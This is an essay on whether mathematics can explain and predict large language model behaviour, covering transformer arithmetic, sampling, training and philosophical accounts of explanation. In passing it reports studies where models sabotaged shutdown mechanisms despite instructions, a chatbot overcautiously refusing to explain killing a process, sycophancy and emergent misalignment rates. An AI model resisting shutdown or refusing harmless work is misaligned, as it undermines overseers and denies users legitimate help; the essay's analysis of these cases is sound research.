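# Whether mathematics can explain and predict the behaviour of large language models

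## A language model as a mathematical function

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and returns, for every word or piece of a word in a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce answers by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time. Companies build these programs by adjusting billions of numbers until the probabilities fit a very large collection of text.

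The program is a mathematical function, f(x; θ), where x is the text, θ is the set of adjusted numbers, called the weights, and the output is a list of probabilities. The same text gives the same list, apart from small rounding differences between runs on real hardware. Anyone who has the weights can write down every operation, so some people think mathematics could derive everything a model does. Whether it can depends a good deal on what one wants to derive and where the weights came from.

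### From a text to a list of probabilities

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. An architecture is a fixed sequence of operations with empty places for the weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Phuong and Hutter (2022) knew of no published pseudocode for it, so they wrote their own in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. Their pseudocode covers the model, its training and its use in fewer than 50 lines.

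The program first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "happi" and "ness". The usual way to build the list of tokens is to repeatedly merge the most common pair of neighbouring symbols. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) shows this on the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede, which has three symbols instead of the original eight. On large collections of real text, the same procedure yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

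Each token then needs a numerical form. The model stores one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary, its embedding. In the simplest versions it also stores one vector for every position in the text, and adds the two:

eₜ = E[xₜ] + P[t]

Here xₜ is the token at position t, E is the table of token vectors and P is the table of position vectors. Each vector had 512 entries in the original transformer, and Breeden says the usual range is now 1,000 to 10,000. He also says that tokens with similar meanings lie close together in this space. This is only a tendency, because nothing in the training procedure ensures it, as Baptista and colleagues point out.

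A vector from a table is the same in "river bank" and "bank account". The operation that brings in the context is attention, which is a weighted average. For the position it is updating, the model multiplies the current vector by a matrix of weights to get a "query" q. With two further matrices it computes a "key" kⱼ and a "value" vⱼ for every position j up to and including that one. It then forms

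output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

and d is the length of the key vectors. Suppose the scores q·kⱼ/√d for three positions are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector consists mostly of the first position's value. Breeden objects to the customary names on the ground that no position queries anything and nobody looks anything up, and he is right that they suggest more than the formula contains. A model carries out several such averages side by side, each with its own matrices. The original design had eight.

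After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately:

FFN(h) = W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of weights, and the maximum replaces every negative entry with zero. Many later models use a smoother function. Without the maximum, the two matrices could be combined into one, and the feed-forward step could only stretch, rotate and shift its input. The model adds the result of each step to that step's input and rescales the numbers to keep them in a manageable range. It then repeats attention and feed-forward in the next layer, with new weights. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six such layers in each half of their translation model.

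At the end the model turns the vector h at the last position into one score zᵢ for each token in the vocabulary, by multiplying h with a last matrix. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The pᵢ are all positive and add up to 1. A forward pass is one run through these steps, from a text to the probabilities for its next token.

Baptista and colleagues describe other designs. Some models replace attention with a running summary of the text so far, and others generate a whole block of text at once by removing noise from it step by step. These models are also explicit functions whose weights come from training, so most of what follows applies to them too.

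### From one token to a whole text

A forward pass concerns a single token. To get the probability of a longer text one multiplies:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is an identity of probability theory and assumes nothing about language. For example, a model that has received "The cat sat on" might give "the" a probability of 0.5, then "mat" 0.2, and then the full stop 0.9. The probability that it completes the sentence in exactly this way is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, so over many runs about nine in a hundred would end this way. This sequence probability measures how likely the model is to produce the text, not whether the text is true.

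The program produces text by picking a token from the list, appending it and running the function again. It usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is called token sampling. Most systems let the user or operator sharpen or flatten the probabilities first by setting a number τ, the temperature. In Phuong and Hutter's formulation, the program replaces each probability p with a quantity proportional to p^(1/τ), so τ = 1 changes nothing. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the highest to 0.66 and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.42. As τ approaches zero, the program takes the most probable token every time.

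That last procedure, greedy decoding, removes chance but does not always find the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, while the most probable next token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a two-token text with probability 0.24, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Being sure of finding the most probable text would require comparing all candidates, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. Baptista and colleagues call the general problem intractable. The probability of any one text is easy to compute, but a question about all possible texts can be infeasible to answer even though the formula for the answer fits on one line.

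A chatbot's behaviour therefore depends on both the function and the rule for picking tokens. Changing the temperature, for example, changes the distribution of answers even when the weights stay the same.

### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights, and a model with random weights produces gibberish. The program runs the model on a passage from its training data and computes an error, or loss:

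loss(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

For every position this adds a penalty that is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. In the example of the cat, with natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11. Their sum, 2.41, is also minus the logarithm of 0.09, so lowering the loss on a text and raising its sequence probability are the same thing. The program next works out the gradient ∇loss, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step the other way:

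θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ)

Engineers choose the step size η. This update is called gradient descent, and training repeats it over a large amount of text. Meta trained its LLaMA-3 models, for instance, on about 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion for LLaMA-2. In practice, engineers use refined versions of the same basic update.

The result continues text well and is not yet much of an assistant, so developers train it further. For a particular task, such as answering medical questions, they can keep the same loss and substitute a smaller set of suitable examples. Training on preferences needs a different formula. A reward function, which developers usually fit to people's judgements of which answers are better, gives each text a score, and training looks for weights that maximise

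average reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model)

The divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly the formula penalizes that movement. Baptista and colleagues note that the model has to generate texts during this training, because the formula scores the model's own output, whereas the next-token loss only needs existing texts. The formula also works with other kinds of score, for example whether a piece of computer code passes its tests. After such training, the probabilities are no longer fitted only to text that people have written.

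People write the architecture and the training rule, select the data and decide what to reward, but nobody writes the weights. If an ordinary program rounds a price upwards, a programmer can look for the line that does it. But a transformer's fifty lines of code are the same whether the model translates Greek or outputs noise, and only the weights differ. Breeden says the structure in the weight matrices is "found, not specified".

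As an exception, researchers set the parameters of some transformers by hand, though not large ones, so that the network carries out a chosen algorithm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects the common constructions. These show what the architecture could do, but researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether training produces anything similar.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a trained network as architecture, data, task and learning rule. It notes that all four are explicit and that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value during training. It argues that a theory is still hard to build because the ingredients interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions and the training data have no simple description. Many companies do not report what data they trained on,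 however, so outsiders often cannot examine all four ingredients.

### Four questions about behaviour

"Explaining a model's behaviour" can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement about whether mathematics can do it comes from running them together. Take a chatbot that sometimes refuses harmless requests. A user asks how to kill a process on his computer (that is, to stop a program), and it declines to help with violence. One could ask:

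1. What does the model do on this one input? An answer would be the probability of this particular refusal, or of a refusal in any wording, after this exact prompt.
2. How often does it do this over many inputs? An answer would be a rate, say 3 per cent of harmless requests. It requires an input distribution, a statement of which inputs the model receives and how often. The rate will be higher among system administrators than among people asking for recipes, with the same weights.
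3. Which internal process produces the refusal? Perhaps some part of the network responds to the word "kill" whatever follows it, or perhaps the network represents the request as a threat to a person.
4. Why did training produce that process? It may be that the preference data contained many violent requests with that word and hardly any about computers.

Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. Running the model gives the probability of a given refusal but not the reason for it. Two models could both refuse 3 per cent of harmless requests, one because of single words and the other because of the length of the prompt, and their refusal rates would diverge once users changed how they write. An engineer might locate the exact computation that responds to "kill" without knowing what in the training data produced it, which he would need to know to keep it out of the next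 model.

Mechanistic interpretability addresses the question about internal processes by trying to recover the algorithms of a trained network from its weights and internal states. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review put together by Apollo Research, describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities well enough to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. It adds that the methods still need conceptual and practical improvement. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, lists among the open problems the size of the leading models and the possibility that some of their processing is too spread out for a person to comprehend.

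Learning theory is the study of why training produces the models it does. Researchers in the field originally studied which functions a simple model can represent and when a model that fits a finite sample will also do well on new cases. Large neural networks do better than the classical guarantees can explain, and Simon and colleagues argue that the field is now becoming an empirical science of the training process, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Their theory would mainly describe coarse averages, such as how the error falls during training, and they say explicitly that it should not try to describe everything. Even if it fully achieved those aims, it could still fail to explain why a particular chatbot refused a particular request.

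## The argument that behaviour follows from construction

*A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* clearly states the view that a model's construction determines its behaviour. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who also writes as Halvar Flake, published it on his blog, ADD / XOR / ROL, in July 2025. He is baffled that intelligent people attribute values, ethics or consciousness to what he regards as matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps in between. He wrote the post as a longer answer to someone who had objected that a brain is likewise just some proteins and currents.

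Dullien pictures each token as a point in a space of n dimensions, so that a text is a path from point to point. The model takes in the last c points and returns probabilities for the next one, which the program uses to pick a point at random. Each step adds the new point to the path and drops the oldest one. Choosing the random numbers beforehand makes this procedure a deterministic mapping from paths to paths, (Rⁿ)ᶜ → (Rⁿ)ᶜ, which is the function f(x; θ) with token sampling built in. For Dullien, making a model safe means being able to calculate and limit the probability that it produces an undesirable path.

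The reasoning that people build on this picture has five steps:

1. A language model is a known mathematical function.
2. What a known function does follows from its definition.
3. Whatever follows from the definition, one can calculate.
4. So mathematics can explain and predict the model's behaviour.
5. So words such as "values" and "goals" are out of place.

Dullien does not set out the argument this way and would not agree with all of it. He holds that models are functions and that human terms do not fit them, but he says nobody can yet do the calculation that matters most. *LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand* (2025), a personal blog post, states the middle of the argument more boldly. It claims that people understand the mathematics because they built the models and the hardware, and that those who call the inner workings unknowable are spreading a myth.

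### Who knows the function

Anyone can download the weights of an open model and write out its function, but most of the strongest models are closed, and outsiders can reach them only by sending text to the developer's service. On 12 June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) had a script send the word "hi" to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 about once a minute. The 36th attempt returned a greeting, but the 37th returned an error message stating that the model was not available and that he should use another. The function f(x; θ) does not include a company's decision to withdraw a model, so even the weights would not have helped him foresee the error.

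The developer's own staff do have the weights, but they deploy more than the model. Operators put instructions before the user's text, screen the answers, and connect the model to search engines, files or a shell, which is a program that carries out typed commands. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next input. The function stays the same, but its inputs now come from websites and other people's folders, for which nobody has a formula. Dullien himself makes a similar point when he finds it unsurprising that an AI agent could become an "insider threat", because anything can happen once a random text generator feeds a shell. Deleting a folder may be harmless or ruinous depending on its contents, which the model's weights do not record.

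So the first step holds for the bare model, for someone who has it. The second is hard to dispute, since the weights, the input and the random numbers determine the output, apart from rounding. But this is little help to anyone who wants to know what the model does in general. *LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand* compares a model's developers with a C programmer who never sees the machine code that the compiler produces. The programmer knows what the program does only because he wrote the source code and the compiler preserves its meaning. A language model's developers have no such source code, only the weights, which are the equivalent of the machine code.

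### From one text to all texts

The same post introduces language models with a toy program, and the toy is a case in which the argument succeeds. The program counts which word follows which in the text "See Spot. See Spot run. Run Spot run." After "see" comes "Spot" every time. After "Spot" comes "run" two times in three, and otherwise the sentence ends. After "run" comes "Spot" one time in three, and otherwise the sentence ends. (The post gives one half for both of these last cases, which is a miscount.) Let a be the average number of words still to come after "Spot", and b the average number after "run". Then

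a = ⅔(1 + b) and b = ⅓(1 + a)

which gives a = 8/7. Sentences that begin with "See" therefore have 2 + 8/7 words on average, a little over three. The program can produce sentences of any length, so this is an average over infinitely many texts, and two lines of school algebra settle it without generating a single one.

It works because the next word depends only on the word before, so the table of probabilities needs just one row per word. If the next token depended on the previous 20, and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, the table would need 50,000²⁰ rows, or about 10⁹⁴. A language model replaces the table with a network that computes any row on demand, and nobody knows of comparably short equations for its averages.

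Dullien calls it "trivial" to compute the probability that a model produces one given text, and he is right. What he wants, however, is the probability of any undesirable text at all. If U is the set of undesirable texts, then for an input x this is

P(U | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every text y in U

There are about 10⁹⁴ candidate texts of exactly 20 tokens, the length of a longish sentence. A computer that had scored a trillion texts every second since the Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10²⁹ by now. A harmful set of instructions may well be hundreds of tokens long.

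A sum can have a huge number of terms and still be manageable. The probabilities of all texts add up to 1, which we know without adding them, and the toy program's average had infinitely many terms. Such a sum is manageable when the set it covers matches some regularity in the function, but nobody has found a suitable regularity here. Dullien writes that if we could compute the sum, we could say that a model will generate an undesirable sequence "once every N model evaluations". He adds that this is not possible "currently", and calls it the mathematical and computational problem that people need to solve. Researchers can bound or estimate some sums of this kind without going through all the terms.

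Dullien's "once every N" also requires an input distribution. He notes that for every undesirable text shorter than the context length c, a context can be chosen to make that text as probable as possible. Asking the model to repeat the text word for word will often make it much more probable. A limit on the rate that held for every conceivable input could therefore be too high to be useful, so a useful rate has to be an average over the inputs people actually send.

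Mathematics alone cannot define U. Dullien says that people largely fail to describe "undesirable" except by example. Training on examples of texts to avoid and texts to prefer can push the probabilities in roughly the right direction, but calculating a sum requires a rule for deciding whether each text counts as undesirable. A rule about texts alone probably could not do this, because whether a text is undesirable can depend on its context. For example, "Mix the bleach with the ammonia" is dangerous advice in an answer about cleaning but appropriate as a quotation in a safety leaflet.

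An experiment on emergent misalignment shows how much depends on the rule. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to give harmful answers on many subjects after further training on narrow material. Another language model, the judge, usually scores the answers, and an answer counts as misaligned if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored existing answers, varying the judge and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. These choices alone moved the share of misaligned answers between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, only on unpopular tastes in art and design, and found that 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Even an exact value for the sum would therefore apply only to the rule used to calculate it.

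That leaves the fourth step. Someone who could do these sums could make predictions in the full sense, at least about rates, but this would leave open why the rates are what they are.

### "Values" and "goals"

Even if all the calculations were feasible, Dullien would say that human concepts such as goals do not apply to functions. He finds it as odd to ask whether a model might "wake up" as to ask the same of a weather simulation. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) makes the related argument that treating a model of the mind as a mind is a category mistake. On this view, a language model has no opinion about Mao, whatever it writes about him, because it only models a distribution of token sequences.

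Philosophers have mostly objected to the word "only" in the claim that language models only predict the next token. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the name Redescription Fallacy for the inference that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity because its operations can be described as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Such a description may be correct, but finding out whether the system models the capacity takes experiments on trained models. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of guessing a missing symbol in a geometrical proof. A reader who knows geometry and has seen the previous page can be almost certain of the answer. The paper concludes that very good prediction necessarily involves some sort of understanding. The example doesn't prove this, since it is about how a person would do the task, but it does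 show that prediction can involve understanding.

According to Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) in *Deflating Deflationism*, the argument from matrix multiplication would have to show that the low-level account competes with the psychological one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and that the low-level account is better. They doubt that the two usually compete. A neurologist can describe how a woman's arm went up and a friend can say that she wanted to vote yes, and most people accept both. Anyone who treats the two kinds of account as rivals for models must either do the same for people or explain the difference. Dullien sees a difference because he thinks nobody can begin to put a probability on what a person will say. But this concerns what we can calculate, and gives no reason to think that a thing with calculable outputs lacks goals.

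In some cases the explanations do compete, as Grzankowski and colleagues concede. The training text is full of people reporting their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model produces such reports whether or not it experiences anything. Dullien lists consciousness and values together, but his argument is much stronger about consciousness than about values.

The low-level account has the drawback that it fits any result. Psychologists test children with a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out, then ask where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly but fails on the next version of the story, matrix multiplication caused both results. The hypothesis that the model can represent what other people believe at least predicts success on new versions, so it can turn out to be wrong.

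In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2025) proposes a test for deciding which level of explanation to use. A state makes the difference to an action if the action would not happen without it, and would still happen with it in other, similar circumstances. The intention to vote yes passes this test, but the exact state of the voter's neurons does not, because slightly different firing would also have raised the arm. The same test applies to the chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a process. If it refuses every request containing "kill" but answers violent requests that avoid the word, then the word makes the difference, and the refusals should not be attributed to an aim to prevent violence. If its refusals depend on whether a request is threatening, however it is worded, the aim is the better explanation, even though the same multiplications produced each refusal.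 List does not claim to settle how current systems would do on this test. On his view that has to be found out by investigation, so "no goals" does not follow from "mathematical function" alone.

Researchers who study AI agents report some success with psychological descriptions. *Trilemma* (2026) defends its use of human terms on the ground that guessing an agent's goal from the first half of a run makes it possible to forecast the second half far better. It makes no claim about mental states and acknowledges that it is often hard to establish whether an agent holds a particular belief at a given moment.

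Whether these useful goals and beliefs are real depends on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of philosophical accounts allow systems built on language models to have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalists, who require an inner organisation like the human one, may disagree. Grzankowski and colleagues define a belief minimally, as an internal state that has content and plays the right causal role in behaviour. They accept that this may be false or incomplete as an account of human belief. Under this definition, much of the disagreement with Dullien is about whether the word "belief" should be used for such states.

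### The case for plain wording

Dullien has a better argument than the one about mathematical objects. He proposes to replace talk of ethical constraints and of harmful actions in pursuit of goals with the plain statement that nobody can ensure that the function will generate no harmful sequences, partly because nobody knows how to specify those sequences. This is less exciting but much more useful to someone who wants to start work, because it includes a quantity, the probability, and makes clear that two things are missing, the set U and a way to do the sum. The claim that "the model has bad values" has no unit, and it is unclear which measurement would refute it.

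There is evidence that using human terms for models' behaviour misleads researchers. Gupta and colleagues describe studies in which models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow it. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour, which could easily be taken for self-preservation, to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also compare two tests of "situational awareness". One consists entirely of tasks on a Linux computer, and the other consists largely of questions to answer. A model could do well on one and badly on the other because they measure different things, which the shared name hides.

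The vocabulary can also narrow the search for remedies. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, discuss sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user. Researchers who think of it as a character flaw may try prompts about independence and self-assertion. Ibrahim and Cheng instead suggest detailed specifications of what a system should do in each role, such as assistant or teacher, and methods from control theory that keep its outputs within stated bounds. This is close to what Dullien asks for, but person-like wording is becoming more common. Using a program that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", they found such wording in just over 40 per cent of abstracts on language models in January 2023 and in 48 per cent by December 2024.

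But none of these critics goes as far as Dullien. Gupta and colleagues say that the human framing is not invalid, and Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to eliminate it. Researchers can also define a human word strictly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires that a deceptive system mislead someone with false information while keeping an accurate representation of the truth. An experimenter can look for both, but a list of forbidden texts would miss the accurate representation.

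Avoiding words for personality also has drawbacks. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, a direct reply to Dullien, Goedecke agrees that language models are functions from sequences to sequences. But he points out that developers train chatbots to write as one consistent person might, so words for personality fit the result. For example, OpenAI's model 4o was more "obsequious" than its model o3. Saying that 4o more often produced sequences that a human would read as obsequious is more accurate, but it is longer and no easier to measure. It also still depends on a human reader's judgement, as does Dullien's word "undesirable".

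## When a calculation counts as an explanation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97. Someone with the weights could answer the question "Why Paris?" by working through the forward pass on paper until they reached 0.97. For a model with 8 billion weights, this takes roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for every token of the prompt. The calculation doesn't mention what the model knows or wants, so it should suit Dullien. Whether it explains the answer depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have argued about since the 1940s.

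### Deduction from laws

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated explanation as a kind of deduction. In one of their examples, someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, and the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The explanation deduces the drop and the rise from conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water) and general laws (how much glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat).

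Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for explaining an event. The event must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, and the premises must be testable and true. In their view, a prediction has the same form, but someone makes the deduction before the event. A blown tyre therefore doesn't fully explain a crash, because nobody could have predicted the crash from the tyre alone.

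The forward pass meets all four requirements. The conditions are the prompt and the weights. The law is that, for every θ and x, any machine that correctly runs this architecture with weights θ on text x outputs f(x; θ). The figure of 0.97 follows by arithmetic, anyone with the weights can test it, and it is true apart from rounding. If the program picks its tokens at random, only the probability of the answer follows. Hempel and Oppenheim left statistical laws aside, but Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) added an inductive mode of explanation to the deductive one.

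Philosophers usually credit Sylvain Bromberger with the best-known counterexample. A flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun stands 40 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 / tan 40° = 11.9 metres long, and this deduction explains its length. The same law also gives the height from the shadow, 11.9 × tan 40° = 10. That deduction meets the four requirements as well, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow; it is that high because somebody ordered a 10-metre pole. A deduction that infers a cause from its effect does not explain the cause.

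The forward pass calculates from cause to effect, starting with the prompt and going through the layers to the answer. But one can also calculate backwards with the same formulas. Suppose the last matrix gives "Paris" a score of 5.0, which is the sum of an unknown weight times 2 and other terms that total 4.4. The weight must then be 0.3. This deduction is valid, but the model's answer doesn't explain the weight, which got its value in training.

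### The peg and its particles

In "Philosophy and Our Mental Life", Hilary Putnam objects that such deductions contain too much detail. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) retells his example with measurements. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole with sides of 1 inch. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch fits through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches (15/16 × √2) from corner to corner. In principle, a physicist could derive the same result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this derivation was either no explanation or a "terrible" one. He thought the explanation from the dimensions was better because it is more general, and he quotes with approval Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation "is invariant under small perturbations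 of the assumptions".

For the answer "Paris", the forward pass is the derivation from the particles. An engineer can usually round the weights to fewer digits without changing the answer. A user can reword the question, which changes nearly every number in the calculation, and still get "Paris". The 16 billion steps do not show which changes would have mattered. The model may answer "Paris" to almost any question that mentions France, or only to questions about the capital. The calculation for the original prompt fits both hypotheses. A question about France's largest port would separate them, since the right answer is Marseille.

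Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. It would be wrong to say that the peg went through the square hole because it was green, since its colour had no effect, whereas its particles did. Likewise, it would be wrong to say that the model answered "Paris" because its computer stood in Virginia, but the multiplications did produce the answer.

Even if other particles in the same shape would have behaved in the same way, that would not show that only the shape mattered. Sober points out that a fair comparison would also have to change the shape while keeping the particles as they are, which is impossible.

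Sober adds that scientists often want the detail. When they ask why smoking causes cancer, they look for the carcinogenic substances in the smoke, even if different cigarettes contain different ones. Similarly, an engineer who has to correct a model after a country moves its capital needs to know which weights to change. Sober is right that the forward pass gives real causes. But Putnam's complaint about the quality of the explanation still stands, because someone who read the whole calculation could not say what the model would do if the question were slightly different.

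### What the Martians miss

In *True believers*, Dennett (1981) imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. An Earthling predicts that a man who gets out of his car to buy a bottle will get back in afterwards. The Martian makes the same prediction by following every particle, and cannot understand how the Earthling managed without doing so. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett uses the Martians to raise the objection to his own view that, if physics predicts everything, beliefs and desires may be only a shortcut for observers who can't do the physics.

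Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But they would miss the pattern unless they saw that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

A Martian with a model's weights could correctly calculate the probabilities of "Paris", "It's Paris." and "The capital of France is Paris" after each of a thousand differently worded prompts. But unless he noticed that the prompts were all versions of one question and the three texts all gave the same answer, he could not predict the response to the next prompt without calculating again.

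Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item. The pattern can be real even if nobody has found that description. His examples are pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which take 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form regular black bars, a short sentence can describe them, but the sender must also specify any dots that are wrong. If one dot in a hundred is wrong at random, an efficient code for these exceptions needs about 73 bits. With one in four wrong it needs about 730, and with half wrong it needs all 900, so there is no longer a pattern.

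Dennett's other example resembles a language model more closely. In the Game of Life, every cell of a grid is on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. This is the only rule, nothing is hidden, and anyone can calculate the next state without error. Mathematicians have proved that the grid can contain a general-purpose computer of perhaps 10¹³ cells, which can play chess. Someone who realises that it is playing chess can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction may fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells damage the machine. Still, nobody would know to look for chess just from knowing the rule.

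Higher-level descriptions are not always useful. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that it is useful to describe an animal as seeking food because it does so in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. If a model gave the right capital only after the exact words "The capital of" and a country's name, a description of that one mechanism would cover every case, and saying that the model knows its capitals would add nothing. If the model also answers French questions, crossword clues and riddles about capitals, saying that it knows them covers cases that otherwise seem to have nothing in common.

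### Levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr sorted descriptions of a system into three levels that are now widely used. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices (computational), perhaps digit by digit with carrying (algorithmic), using cogs or transistors (implementational).

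For the question about France, the computational description is that the model returns the capital of a named country, which lowers the loss on text where capitals follow such questions. An algorithmic description might be that the model retrieves facts about France and then selects the capital, or that it stores each whole question with its answer. The implementation consists of the stored numbers and the chips that multiply them. The forward pass is harder to place. It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, since it specifies every step, but it has the same form for a question about capitals as for a line of poetry, so it is not the algorithm for finding capitals.

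Simon and colleagues divide the field differently, comparing their theory of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. One could add a psychology of models, which would study their answers in experiments without examining their internals. Marr's levels all describe the same computation, whereas the physics in this comparison is mostly about how the weights came about, which Marr's scheme does not cover. Simon and colleagues do agree with Putnam about the amount of detail, remarking that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world.

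None of this shows how the levels are related. Physicists have the same difficulty relating particles to continuous fluids. Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's account of patterns to that case and concludes that it gives only part of the answer.

### Does understanding need a short description?

All of these proposals assume that there is something shorter to find. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considered networks in which researchers know every connection, the learning rule and the complete training history, and left open what it would mean to understand such a network.

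In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand the code, but they cannot say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that, so far, people have only understood things they could describe compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules never to lose. Nobody knows a short list of rules for Go, and any short list would leave out rules that still matter a good deal. Everyday knowledge is no easier to shorten. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and neither fact follows from anything simpler. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not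 readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 numbers, and nobody could read the compressed versions either. The two therefore recommend asking how a network learns instead of how it works.

National capitals show both the strength and the limits of this argument. No rule implies that the capital of France is Paris and not Lyon, so a model that knows 195 capitals has to store each one separately. If each is chosen from a thousand cities, this takes nearly 2,000 bits. But the procedure for using these facts may be short, such as identifying the country and looking up its capital. An explanation can describe that procedure without listing the capitals.

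Some evidence suggests that training can produce simpler procedures. In "grokking", a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly does well on new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's complexity, measured by the length of its shortest description or a proxy for that length, typically falls during this change. Even so, the shortest description of a large language model may be too long for a person to understand.

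An explanation has to be quick to use as well as short. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned entirely from games against itself, so its training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training determine its weights. A short program can generate suitable random numbers. The weights therefore have a very short description in the strict mathematical sense, but to learn anything about a particular move from it, one would have to repeat the training.

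An explanation does not have to be complete. Lillicrap and Kording grant that a rough model of eye movements could be useful, but they expect rough models of harder tasks to perform badly. Poor performance would matter if the explanation had to replace the network, but someone who wants to know why the model answered "Paris" does not need an explanation that reproduces the model's other abilities. Dennett describes two people who bet on the same data, one with a simple rule that is often wrong and one with a complicated rule that is wrong less often. Both can get rich if they allow for their errors. But if the question is about rare harmful answers, the cases that the simple rule gets wrong may be the only ones that matter.

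Lillicrap and Kording also accept that a superhuman machine might understand what people cannot. Some researchers already work on explanations for computers to check, such as proofs about a model's accuracy. A proof of a million lines could support a reliable prediction even if nobody had read it. It would still need to be shorter than a check of every possible input, or it would be another list of results. So an explanation that covers many inputs must be compressed, but not necessarily enough for a person to understand it.

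They also doubt the comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and retain traces of its past going back to birth. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either. This counts against a theory that uses a handful of variables to explain everything a trained model does, but much less against a theory of averages such as Simon and colleagues want.

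### Criteria for a good explanation

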